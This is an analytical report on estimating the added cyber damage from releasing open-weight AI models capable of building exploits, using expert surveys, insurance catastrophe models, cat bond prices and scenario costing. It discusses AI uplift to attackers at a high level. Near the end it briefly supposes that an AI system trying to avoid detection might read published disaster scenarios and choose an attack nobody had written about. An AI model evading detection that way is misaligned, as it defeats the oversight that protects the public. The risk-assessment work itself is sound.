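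Four months is about 120 days. In the faster case, defenders have 54 days to find flaws that they can still fix before the release. In the slower case, even a flaw found on the first day remains unpatched on many machines when the weights are released. A developer could improve defenders' odds by tying the release date to the share of machines patched instead of a fixed number of months. AI might also shorten the 52 days, although Project Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws suggests that writing and checking patches is still slow.

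Some respondents argued that publishing the weights later would cancel most of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model indefinitely. The authors are less sure about the long run. They expect a release to raise the risk for between two weeks and three months, while patches spread. Six to 12 months after release, defenders should start to benefit as companies replace old programs with AI-checked ones. If the added risk lasted only three months, the model's estimated damage for the year would be between $250 million and $2.5 billion, down from $1 billion to $10 billion.

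### How much weight the survey can bear

The expert figures on capability and willingness come from four people, so each median is the midpoint between the two middle answers. One different participant could have changed the 57% or the 35% considerably. The experts were recruited because they were easy to reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the report. The superforecasters are a larger group, but their track record comes from questions that events could settle, unlike most of the questions here.

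Before answering, participants read a 16-page version of the draft. It left out the draft's probabilities, so it couldn't anchor anyone to a number. But it kept the draft's account of the threat, which may be one reason the panel agreed so readily that exploits are the main obstacle. Participants never discussed their answers with one another, so they couldn't find out why one person thought mid-level states had a 5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit and another thought it was over 50%.

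The agreement between the authors and the panel is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors moved some of their own estimates toward the panel's. They did this for the ability of ten-person teams and mid-level states to develop exploits, where the evidence was ambiguous, and for the ability of the three less capable classes to complete the remaining steps. These estimates can't count as independent confirmation. The authors kept their low figures for willingness, where the two groups differ most.

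The forecast also excludes worms that change as they spread, such as the laboratory prototype described in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), so the total risk from AI-enabled worms could be higher.

The panel badly underestimated the pace of AI. According to the report's summary, the median expert expected the condition to be met in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, though the main text gives 2032 and 2030. The authors now call these dates conservative. In an Anthropic test on known Firefox flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181.

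Expert teams with large computing budgets produced the exploits Anthropic had demonstrated by mid-2026, and none of those exploits had every feature of the elite class. Even so, Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet the condition. Anthropic's judgment in September that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself makes this more likely. But the condition is about what a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could do with a model in three months, so testing it would require a trial with such people.

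## Insurers' catastrophe models

An insurer that covers thousands of companies against hacking could receive claims from a large share of them in the same week. To decide how much money to hold for such a week, insurers use catastrophe models, which simulate disasters that have mostly never happened. GovAI's forecast covers only worms that damage data, but catastrophe models also simulate failures such as cloud outages.

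### From storms to software

Insurers first used catastrophe models for natural disasters. A hurricane model contains thousands of simulated storms, each with a yearly rate based on more than a century of records. For every storm, the model calculates the wind speed at each insured building. A damage function converts wind speed into a repair cost, and the policy terms determine how much of that cost the insurer pays.

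A cyber model has the same parts, but shared technology takes the place of geography. A bank in Ohio and a shipping firm in Denmark can fail together if they rent servers from the same cloud provider, so modelers need a map of which companies depend on which products. According to *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, the modeling company CyberCube divides each event in its catalog into four parts: the attacker, the methods, the technology that many victims share, and the losses. Many of the worst simulated events involve American operating systems and cloud providers, according to CIO Influence.

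The last step converts economic loss to insured loss, which can be much smaller. Suppose an attack shuts 10,000 companies for four days and costs each $1 million a day, or $40 billion in all. Only 3,000 have cyber insurance, and their policies exclude the first day and pay at most $2 million per company. Insurers pay 3,000 × $2 million = $6 billion. If the shutdown lasts eight days, the economic loss doubles to $80 billion, but insurers still pay $6 billion.

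### Average annual loss and the exceedance curve

A catastrophe model's output is a long list of events, each with a yearly rate and a loss. Multiplying each loss by its rate and adding up the results gives the average annual loss, which is the insurers' term for expected annual damage:

Average annual loss = Σ (yearly rate × loss)

The modeling company Verisk estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes worldwide average $171 billion a year. Its *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually* stresses that this is a long-run average and not a forecast of losses in any particular year.

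The exceedance curve comes from the same list. For each amount, it gives the yearly chance of a loss at least that large. The following catalog has only three events:

| Loss | Yearly rate | Added to the average | Rate of a loss at least this large | The same, if all rates double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1 in 10 | $0.5 billion | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 |
| $30 billion | 1 in 50 | $0.6 billion | 1 in 40 | 1 in 20 |
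| $100 billion | 1 in 200 | $0.5 billion | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |

The average annual loss is $1.6 billion. If a release doubled all the rates, the average would rise to $3.2 billion and the $100 billion event would become a 1-in-100-year loss. The marginal damage would be $1.6 billion a year.

Insurers more often quote a single point on the curve, such as the 1-in-200-year loss, but a single point can stay the same even when event rates rise. In this catalog, the 1-in-50-year loss stays at $30 billion when the rates double. The 1-in-200-year loss also stays at $100 billion, because the catalog contains nothing larger. A release estimate should therefore compare averages or whole curves.

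### What the main models estimate

The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ran three cyber models on the same simulated world market, with $16.6 billion in yearly premiums. Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) gives these insured losses:

| Catastrophe model | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube, version 5.5 | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence, version 7 | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
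| Moody's, version 8 | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

The highest estimate is 3.7 times the lowest for the 1-in-50-year loss and 2.3 times for the 1-in-200-year loss. All three companies have since updated their models. Other insurers use a mixture of approaches. Verisk offers a platform for comparing several independent cyber models, and the reinsurer Munich Re has its own assessment of the risk.

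The three curves also have thinner tails than most research on past losses suggests. If each followed a Pareto distribution between the two points, the tail index would be about 2.3 for CyberCube, 1.5 for Cyence and 1.3 for Moody's. On these curves, a loss four times rarer is 1.8 to 3 times larger. It would be 6.5 times larger with the index of 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues fitted to the number of victims per event. Policy limits probably explain part of the difference, since they cap what insurers pay.

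Insured losses also grow when more companies buy insurance. An earlier Guy Carpenter study, described in Carrier Management (2023), put the 1-in-200-year loss at $15.6–33.4 billion, on premiums of about $14 billion. Premiums then grew by 19%, so a substantial part of the rise to $20–46 billion reflects a bigger market rather than a change in the threat from hackers.

### Why the estimates differ

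No cyber catastrophe has yet produced claims on the scale of the simulated ones, so modelers rely heavily on expert judgment. Each year without a major event is also informative, as Guidewire's Stephen Clark argues in Guy Carpenter's report, but the information accumulates slowly. The chance of twenty quiet years is 67% if the true rate is 1 in 50 a year and 90% if it is 1 in 200, so twenty quiet years favor the lower rate by only 1.35 to 1.

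Near misses provide some evidence. CyberCube counted more than 100 events with catastrophic potential in six years, nearly all of which cost insurers very little. To use these events, a modeler still needs expert judgment about how likely each was to turn out worse.

CyberCube and Munich Re collect some of that judgment in surveys. *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model* (Araullo, 2025) reports that experts thought a major malware event could affect 25% of the world's systems and completely compromise about 15%. CyberCube built the survey's findings into version 6 of its model. If there are 2 billion computers and each costs $500 to replace, as Halstead and Righetti assume, replacing 15% of them would cost $150 billion, which happens to equal their upper bound for a modern worm.

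The models also differ in how losses grow with company size. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) compared the same three vendors' models. According to a summary by ICMIF, a federation of mutual insurers, company revenue was the main source of the differences, especially for the largest losses. For example, a company with 100 times the revenue might lose 100 times as much in one model and 10 times as much in another. Industry and country mattered less for the largest events, which hit all kinds of companies at once.

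Modelers also define events differently. Moody's *Unraveling the complexity of cyber risk* argues for broad event definitions because nobody can foresee every interaction between pieces of software. Missing data cause further variation. The insurer Coalition reports that when the broker Gallagher Re tested five cyber models, some results changed by between −55% and +35% when details such as a company's name or industry were missing.

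### How a release would enter the simulation

The release of an AI model could change several inputs to a catastrophe model. An estimator could run the catastrophe model once with present conditions and once with the conditions expected after the release, then subtract the first loss estimate from the second.

The yearly rates rise if more people can build exploits, and each event reaches more companies if an exploit works on more products. In the three-event catalog, raising every rate by half and raising every loss by half both increase the average yearly loss from $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. But only raising the losses creates a $150 billion event, which matters if the decision depends on a damage threshold.

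Attackers who prepare faster also reach more victims. Moody's *Cyber is uncertain, probabilistic and chaotic* describes a flaw that exposes a million companies on the first day and fewer each week as they respond. Suppose half of the companies still exposed fix the flaw each month. An attacker who prepares in one month instead of two can then reach 500,000 companies instead of 250,000.

Slower recovery makes each victim's loss larger. Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks* quotes CyberCube's William Altman, who argues that AI shortens the time between a break-in and the disruption it causes. Companies would then have less chance to stop an attack, and the loss would depend more on how quickly they can restore their systems.

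A catastrophe model can also include benefits to defenders, which SaferAI's risk models leave out. Version 6 of CyberCube's model explicitly represents how security measures reduce the severity of large events, according to Insurtech Insights' *CyberCube Launches Portfolio Manager Version 6*. An estimator could use this to represent companies that patch faster because they have the new AI model. Choosing the new values for all these inputs is the hard part, and they would have to come from tests, trials or expert panels.

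The failure of a popular AI model could harm thousands of companies that depend on it at once. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) concludes that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly. An estimate limited to criminal misuse would miss this damage.

### CyberCube's response to Mythos

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) highlighted the "High" frequency setting in version 6 of its model. The setting simulates a period when attacks are easier to launch or attackers are less reluctant to cause visible disruption, and CyberCube thought both might now be true. The company released version 6 in July 2025, before Mythos, so the setting represents a generally more dangerous world and is not based on tests of what Mythos can do.

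CyberCube also published the chances of an unexpectedly bad year, as measured by the loss ratio (claims as a percentage of premiums). It put the chance of a loss ratio 10 points above plan at 25%, 20 points above at 10%, and 30 points above in the low single digits. On the $16.6 billion of premiums in Guy Carpenter's study, the extra claims would be about $1.7 billion, $3.3 billion and $5 billion, respectively.

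These probabilities come from CyberCube's existing settings, which the company said Mythos was a good reason to review. They describe how much an ordinary year can vary, not how much Mythos would add. A second set of probabilities, conditional on a release, would provide that estimate. If the chance of a 30-point rise went from 3% to 10% because of a release, and those extra bad years would otherwise have had claims as planned, expected claims would increase by about $350 million a year.

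CyberCube uses 2019 as its precedent. Loss ratios across the US industry rose by an average of 30 percentage points that year, and insurers grasped the scale of the losses only in early 2020, when they saw the full year's accounts. CyberCube attributes the rise to BlueKeep, a serious Windows flaw, and to the rapid spread of ransomware that gangs rent out to other criminals. The second cause was a new way of organizing crime, so 2019 is weak evidence about what a purely technical advance would do, but it does show that losses can rise that far within a year, before insurers can change their prices.

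CyberCube sells its models to insurers, and its article ends by calling their products "more relevant now than ever before." Concern about Mythos is good for its business. The probabilities are still useful because they are specific enough to check against what happens in later years.

In *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?*, written for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Weiss suggests revisiting assumptions about how often losses happen, both in general and within catastrophe models. Weiss cites ransomware as a precedent, which cost insurers $500 million in 2019 and eight to twelve times as much in 2025. Weiss is most concerned about shared suppliers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, whose recent outages came close to causing very large claims.

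Weiss also discusses a test by the security company XBOW in which Mythos was clearly better than earlier AI models at finding flaws in websites. Its lead shrank as the budget grew. If this also holds for real attacks, a release would add more attacks by people with little money than by rich gangs and states.

Many such attacks would be too small to appear in a catastrophe model. Cyence estimates that claims would equal 174% of premiums in a 1-in-100 year in the United States (Guy Carpenter, 2025). A single catastrophe accounts for 105 percentage points of that, or $9.9 billion, and ordinary claims make up the other 69. A 20% rise in ordinary claims would cost insurers another $1.3 billion without changing the catastrophe estimate, so an estimate of the damage from a release has to count both kinds of claims.

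### What catastrophe bond prices imply

Investors also put a price on large cyber losses through catastrophe bonds. They place money in a company set up for the bond, which holds it in safe assets, and the insurer pays them a yearly rate for taking the risk. If a defined disaster happens, the insurer receives some or all of the money.

The British insurer Beazley raised $300 million this way in December 2025, four months before the Mythos announcement. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), an entry in a trade publication's directory, lists the terms of the three classes. RMS, a Moody's company, did the modeling.

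| Class | Beazley's loss when payouts start | Modeled yearly chance of a payout | Modeled expected loss | Rate paid to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% |
| B | $600 million | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% |
| C | $500 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% |

Class A's 7% rate is 8.5 times the modeled expected loss. If investors wanted only to break even on average, that rate would imply a payout about once every 12 years, compared with once every 102 years in the model. But investors also want compensation for the risk of losing everything. Bonds covering natural disasters paid 2.97 times expected loss in 2025, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. If cyber investors wanted the same multiple, the 7% rate would imply a payout once every 35 years.

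Applying the 2.97 multiple to the other classes gives a yearly chance of loss of 4.2% for Class B and 4.0% for Class C. These can't both be right, because any loss large enough to reach Class B has already reached Class C. A single multiple is too crude to recover exact probabilities from prices. At most, the prices show that investors either think the model understates the risk or want extra compensation because they can't tell whether it does.

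The amount cyber bonds pay investors above expected loss changes for reasons unrelated to hacking. Beazley's bonds paid 10.5 to 11.3 times expected loss in 2024 and 5.1 to 8.5 times in the latest deal. The rating agency AM Best attributes the fall partly to cyber bonds becoming less novel, and perhaps to insurers explaining their risks better.

An estimator would measure the effect of Mythos by comparing similar bonds from before and after it, but few prices exist for that comparison. Evans noted in September that the main public market had seen no new cyber bonds that year (*ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, 2026). On November 23, Evans reported that Beazley was seeking at least $200 million more (*Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*, 2026). If a class with the same terms as Class A paid 8% instead of 7%, and the multiple stayed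 at 8.5, investors would expect losses about one-seventh higher.

Even a perfect comparison would cover only extreme events. Artemis' *Reinsurance linked investment* (2026) reports that Man Group, an investment manager, considers existing bonds fairly well insulated from advanced AI models, because each event counts separately and payouts start only at high losses. Man Group benefits when investors stay calm, but the record so far supports its view. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports that an outage in November 2026 probably cost insurers between $100 million and $1 billion, well below the level at which cyber bonds pay. According to Artemis, a bond that the reinsurer Swiss Re issued in 2023 required industry losses of $9 billion from one event. NotPetya's insured losses were about $3.3 billion to $4 billion in 2025 terms, so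 two repeats in one year would not have triggered it. A release could raise losses from ordinary cybercrime by billions of dollars without affecting bonds like these.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds that AI developers would issue to cover disasters their own systems cause. It estimates that developers would pay investors 10% to 14% a year, assuming an expected loss of 2% a year, and that five large developers could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. If the price of this cover jumped after a release announcement, the increase would be a direct market estimate of the added risk. However, the 2% is the proposal's own guess, and investors would have to agree in advance on how to prove that a particular AI system caused a disaster.

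### From insured losses to total damage

Most victims of a cyber catastrophe would have no insurance. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* cites a Geneva Association study that found about 90% of cyber losses are uninsured. It also reports that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage cost insurers $300 million to $1.5 billion, while Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies alone lost $5.4 billion. Economic losses were therefore at least 3.6 to 18 times insured losses.

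Applying those multiples to the 1-in-200-year estimates of $20 billion to $46 billion gives a total of roughly $70 billion to $820 billion. The conversion adds more uncertainty than the choice of catastrophe model. One outage is also a poor basis for a multiplier, since a worm that destroyed data could hit a different mix of companies and exceed more policy limits.

Cyber policies commonly exclude war, and many also exclude the most damaging attacks by states. Guy Carpenter accounted for policy exclusions, so its figures may leave out state attacks like NotPetya. This probably distorts the estimate of baseline losses more than the estimate of added losses from a release, since the most capable states can already launch such attacks without a new AI model.

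Exclusions for AI could make insured losses a misleading measure of any increase in damage. CSIS reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. If such exclusions spread to attacks that criminals carry out with AI, insured losses could fall even in a year when total damage rose.

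## Costing disasters that have never happened

Insurers' catastrophe models simulate thousands of events, each only roughly. In scenario costing, analysts take a single disaster, such as a week without a major cloud provider, describe it in detail and trace its losses from the first victims through the rest of the economy. The result is the cost if that disaster happens. To use it in a release estimate, an estimator also needs the disaster's yearly probability with the release (p₁) and without it (p₀):

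Marginal damage per year = (p₁ − p₀) × cost of the disaster

If a disaster would cost $3.5 trillion and a release raises its yearly chance from 1.0% to 1.2%, the release adds $7 billion a year in expected damage. Scenario costing supplies only the $3.5 trillion, so the probabilities have to come from another source, such as an expert panel or a model of attack steps. This calculation also assumes that the release makes the disaster more likely but no worse.

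### An attack on the payments system

The $3.5 trillion comes from a scenario by Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies in which hackers disrupt a major financial payments system. The organizations they attack lose business and pay for repairs. Shops and suppliers that can't pay or get paid then slow down, and consumers lose confidence. The economy recovers fully by the third year. Lloyd's (2023) measures the loss as economic output lost over five years and puts it at $1.1 trillion for the United States, $470 billion for China and $200 billion for Japan. The same partners put the cost of a human pandemic at $13.6 trillion.

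The $3.5 trillion is the average loss across three versions of the attack, weighted by their probabilities. The middle loss in this table follows from the other figures.

| Version | Loss over five years | Probability | Also described as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years |
| Severe | about $9 trillion | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years |

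Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $140 billion. Lloyd's describes the probabilities as covering the next five years, which would make the expected loss $28 billion a year. But a 1-in-30-year event has about a 3.3% chance of happening each year, and if the probabilities are annual, the expected loss is $140 billion a year. Anyone who uses the figure has to choose between these two readings, which differ by a factor of five.

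Lloyd's based the probabilities on past events and a review of publications. In *Counting the economic cost*, it acknowledges that the frequency of such attacks is hard to model with so few precedents. It says this one is unlikely because most payment companies run their own software and keep consumer payments separate from lending between banks, so only an extremely sophisticated attack could bring down the whole system. A powerful hacking model might supply that sophistication, so a probability from 2023 could be too low by now, even if the $3.5 trillion is still right.

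### How losses spread between industries

It is hard to compare the Lloyd's figure with other scenarios, because most studies use their own methods and count different losses. Martin Eling and two co-authors therefore costed six cyber disasters in the same way. Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, an article for the American Academy of Actuaries, explains that they borrowed a tool from disaster economics called the dynamic inoperability input-output model. "Inoperability" is the share of its normal output that an industry can't produce. For each industry:

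Share lost = share lost directly + Σ (dependence on another industry × share that industry loses)

The model also tracks how these shares shrink as each industry recovers at its own speed.

An example with invented numbers shows how the losses spread. Each day, cloud companies produce $10 million of output and retailers produce $100 million. An attack shuts down 40% of cloud output for ten days. Retailers lose 0.5% of their output for every 1% that cloud companies lose. Cloud companies lose a further 0.1% for every 1% that retailers lose, because retailers buy less computing.

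The attack costs the cloud companies $4 million a day directly, and retailers then lose 20% of their output, or $20 million a day. Weaker retail sales make the cloud companies lose another 2% of their output, which makes retailers lose another 1%. Each round of losses is a twentieth the size of the one before, so the totals settle at about 42% of output for cloud companies and 21% for retailers.

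| Assumption | Cloud companies | Retailers | Total over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss only | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| With knock-on losses | $42 million | $211 million | $253 million |
| Backup systems halve retailers' dependence on the cloud | $41 million | $103 million | $144 million |
| The same, and shoppers make 60% of the missed purchases later | $41 million | $41 million | $82 million |

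Knock-on effects multiply the direct loss by six, and two ordinary adjustments then reduce the total by two-thirds. How much people can adjust varies by industry, since a shopper can put off buying a sofa until next week but an airline can't sell seats on a flight that has already left.

Eling gives these losses for the United States:

| Disaster | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Attack on hospitals | $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion |
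| Failure across several critical sectors | $24.2 billion to $47.1 billion |
| Extortion through industrial control systems | $11.6 billion to $34.8 billion |
| Shutdown of city services | $23.3 billion |
| Failure of internet backbone providers | $1.5 billion |
| Failure of a cloud provider | $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion |

The largest figure is about 0.3% of American GDP and about half of what Hurricane Katrina cost, so Eling concludes that insurers could in principle cover such events. The hospital estimate varies tenfold, which Eling attributes to uncertainty about recovery and about how much work hospitals could still do. The assumed recovery time of two to three weeks can explain a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the range probably comes from the share of output that hospitals lose.

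The Lloyd's scenario would cost the United States about 18 times as much as Eling's worst case. The two describe different events, but they also count losses differently. Lloyd's includes lost consumer confidence and follows the economy for five years, while Eling's model counts the output that industries lose until they are running again. If an estimator took one disaster from each source, the difference between the two figures would mostly reflect the methods used.

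Fixed dependence rates are also a simplification, because doubling an outage can more than double the loss. A hospital might cope well when 10% of its systems fail but cancel all surgery when half of them do.

### The Treasury's data call

The US Treasury has insurers cost an imaginary disaster every year. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded in 2002 with a program in which the government shares very large terrorism losses. To find out how the program would work in practice, the Treasury runs a yearly "data call":

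1. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes one imagined attack, with a time, a place and a description of the damage.
2. It publishes the attack along with reporting forms. Insurers had to answer the 2026 call by May 15, under the notice that opened it on March 25, US Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026).
3. Each insurer calculates what its policies would pay, then divides the loss among its customers, itself, its reinsurers and the government.
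4. A contractor collects the answers and removes the insurers' names, and the Treasury adds up the losses.

Answering has been mandatory since 2017. Insurers with less than $1 billion in both premiums and capital don't have to cost the scenario, and the smallest don't have to report at all. The larger domestic insurers that answered in 2026 wrote at least 99.7% of that group's premiums, according to the US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

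The US Treasury's form for insurers, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), describes two simultaneous attacks. Terrorists hijack a cargo jet and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, damaging 11 of them. Malware also shuts down a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of the service is back after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three quarters after three days and all of it after a week, so the average customer loses about three days. In their loss estimates, insurers must allow for customers whose backups keep them running and exclude ransoms, fines and lawsuits.

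Their answers came to about $14.6 billion, of which $12.9 billion was cyber losses. The government would pay about $4.8 billion and later recover it through surcharges on commercial insurance. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, came to about $1.5 billion.

The $12.9 billion is ten times the top of Eling's range for a cloud failure, even though it includes only insured losses. Part of the gap may come from the form's instruction that each insurer choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it the most. Suppose one insurer would lose $3 billion if provider A failed and $1 billion if provider B failed, and a second insurer would lose the reverse. Both would report $3 billion, for a total of $6 billion, but either failure would cost them only $4 billion combined. The instruction is reasonable for testing whether each insurer could survive, but it makes the total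 too high for any single outage.

The form doesn't cover how likely the attack is. For some other attacks, the Treasury got probabilities by running a commercial catastrophe model on data from 61 insurers. For a self-spreading ransomware worm, the model estimated insured losses of $3.3 billion once in 100 years and $49.2 billion once in 1,000 years.

### A data call for AI

Comments to the Treasury in 2026 had already linked the terrorism program to AI. The Washington research institute FDD (2026) warned that one exploit found by AI could hit thousands of organizations that share the same infrastructure. In August, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed that the government run a similar yearly exercise for AI catastrophes.

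Carpenter and colleagues mainly argue that war games about AI already exist, but nobody regularly gives the results to people who can price them. Insurers have the actuaries and computing to do this, and they already estimate losses with money at stake. A government can also require them to take part. Lloyd's had 57 firms in its own scenario exercises in 2023, while the Treasury's call was expected to reach more than 700 insurers in 2017. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the program would cost $4 million to $7 million a year, excluding the insurers' own work, which the Treasury estimates at about 90 hours for each large insurer.

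One difficulty is that the attacks in the Treasury's scenarios happen in one place, while an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger further catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already price the kinds of harm involved, whether or not AI caused them, and that nobody will know what is feasible without trying. Terrorism also looked uninsurable in late 2001. They add that a Treasury scenario of attacks on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion, so the exercise can cover events far larger than the one in Ashburn.

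The existing program would need to request probabilities and have a better way to check the answers before it could support a release decision. Carpenter and colleagues write that the Treasury compares its catastrophe estimates with figures from the states, but the comparison in the Treasury's report covers premiums. An insurer's premiums can match state records even if its estimate for a cloud outage is far off.

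### Adding imagined events to observed ones

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, set out the mathematics behind the proposal. They start from a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random and each costs a random amount:

Total loss by time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If an average of λ disasters happen a year and the average loss from each is ξ, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. In this model, a disaster this year doesn't change the chance of one next year.

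The authors then divide disasters into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Estimates based on history cover only the first group. In each round of "dark speculation," one team writes a detailed story of a disaster, which moves it from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, then estimate its λ and ξ. The organizer adds the result to the running total, publishes it and begins another round. The authors call the total the process-knowable risk estimate:

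Estimate = Σ λξ for observed disasters + Σ λξ for imagined disasters

In this invented example, it comes to $2 billion a year:

| Disaster | Group | Yearly rate | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive worm | Observed | 1 in 10 | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Long cloud outage | Imagined | 1 in 200 | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Collapse of payments | Imagined | 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

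An analyst who doesn't go through this process might still think of some imagined disasters. If π is the chance of thinking of each one, the analyst's error relative to the full estimate is:

Error = (π − 1) × Σ λξ for imagined disasters

With π at 20%, the error is −0.8 × $1.5 billion, or −$1.2 billion, so the analyst expects $0.8 billion a year instead of $2 billion. Leaving out imagined disasters also makes losses look much steadier. If every disaster costs exactly its average, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $1.6 billion for the worm alone and $32 billion for all three disasters.

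To estimate the damage from a release, the organizer would ask the underwriters for two rates per story, one with the model available and one without. If the release doubled the rates of the two imagined disasters and didn't affect the worm's, it would add $1.5 billion a year to expected damage, but an estimate based only on past disasters would show no change.

The error formula measures the analyst's distance from the underwriters' figures, on the assumption that the underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. It doesn't show that the full estimate is close to the truth. If the underwriters put the payments collapse at 1 in 1,000 when the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the true total is about $1 billion, and the analyst who said $0.8 billion was closer. The case for the method therefore depends on how well underwriters judge events that no one has seen.

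### Do vivid stories inflate the numbers?

Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to happen. If an attack needs five steps, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole attack has about a 3% chance of succeeding, however convincing each step sounds. Readers who have just pictured the disaster may estimate a much higher chance.

Carpenter and colleagues call this problem "hyperanxiety," and they propose that the people who write disaster scenarios should not also set their probabilities. Suppose a regulator blocks AI releases when expected damage passes $10 billion a year, and the current estimate is $4 billion. A team then writes a scenario in which AI causes $5 trillion of damage. If the writers give it a 1 in 500 chance per year, it adds $10 billion, which raises the estimate to $14 billion and triggers the ban. Separate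 underwriters might put the chance at 1 in 10,000, which would raise the estimate to only $4.5 billion.

This works only if the underwriters are both calmer than the writers and right. The authors assume that underwriters adjust their rates sensibly as the imagined disaster gets worse, but they don't model how. They concede that if the underwriters panic too, someone who had never heard the story would make a better decision. The 2026 essay relies on the discipline of underwriting to play down the least plausible catastrophes. The Treasury's exercise is weak evidence for that, because insurers must assume that an imaginary attack has happened, and they lose no money if their loss estimates are wrong.

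Underwriters also need to know what class of events a scenario represents. An earlier Treasury scenario put a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The chance of that exact attack is practically zero, but a similar attack in some American city is a real possibility. If underwriters price only the exact scenario, the total comes out far too low. If they price the whole class, and next year's scenario is a similar bomb in Chicago, the total counts the class twice. Someone has to define classes that don't overlap before adding up their prices.

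Detail does have a use beyond realism. Carpenter and colleagues want every story to include at least one step where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In a story about AI-assisted terrorism, for instance, a suspicious request to the AI could trigger checks on laboratories. Identifying such a step gives defenders something to act on even if the loss estimate is poor. It also helps underwriters estimate marginal damage, because they can consider how the attackers would have managed that step without the new model.

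### The disasters nobody thinks of

No list of scenarios is complete, and Carpenter and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They leave disasters nobody has imagined out of their estimate, and argue that even a biased set of scenarios is better than none, as long as writers keep adding new ones. Writers tend to imagine disasters that resemble past events or their own fields, so Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams and outside audits of how the scenarios are written. They would stop only when another scenario costs more to write and price than it is worth in better estimates and defenses, which could take a long time at a few million dollars a year.

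Comparing two independently written lists of disasters gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose two teams each list 20 disasters, and 10 appear on both lists. If every disaster were equally easy to think of, there would be about 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 in all, and 10 would be missing from both lists. The true number missing is probably higher, since people who read the same news tend to overlook the same things. The estimate also covers only the number of missing disasters, not their importance, and one missing disaster could matter more than the other 39.

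The long list can mislead. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have imagined many disasters may underestimate the risk from those they haven't thought of, while someone who never tried to imagine any might naively assume this risk is very large. Publishing the list's total as a minimum would help, but only if the underwriters haven't overpriced the disasters on it.

Real disasters also come in clusters, which the memoryless model rules out. A new exploit can set off several attacks in a row, and a power failure can spread to transport and finance. The authors think their main conclusion still holds and that later versions could include such links. For an AI release, clusters may be normal, because every attacker gets the new AI model on the same day.

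Publishing the stories is also risky because criminals can read them. An AI system trying to avoid detection could read them too, and choose to do something that nobody had written about. The paper suggests keeping some stories private, but acknowledges that secrecy would make it harder for teams to share and combine them.

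## Checking estimates against losses after real releases

The disasters that estimators imagine may never happen, but ordinary criminals can start using a new model within months of its release. Estimators can then compare losses with their predictions, though only indirectly, because nobody can observe what the losses would have been without the release.

Suppose a developer predicts that 1.5% of insured firms will make a cyber claim next year without the release and 1.8% with it. The developer releases the model, and the rate turns out to be 1.5%. The predicted uplift may have been too high. But if better security would have cut the rate to 1.2% without the release, the model added the predicted 0.3 percentage points. A rate of 2.5% would be just as ambiguous, because some other tool could have caused the rise.

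The check is stronger if the developer records predictions for the parts of the estimate, such as how many attackers will use the model, how often they will succeed and which firms they will hit. The estimate was probably too low if many more attackers used the model than predicted and they succeeded where older tools fail. It was probably too high if most attackers who used it would have succeeded with older tools. Either can be true whether total losses rise or fall that year.

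### The record of 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by September 22.

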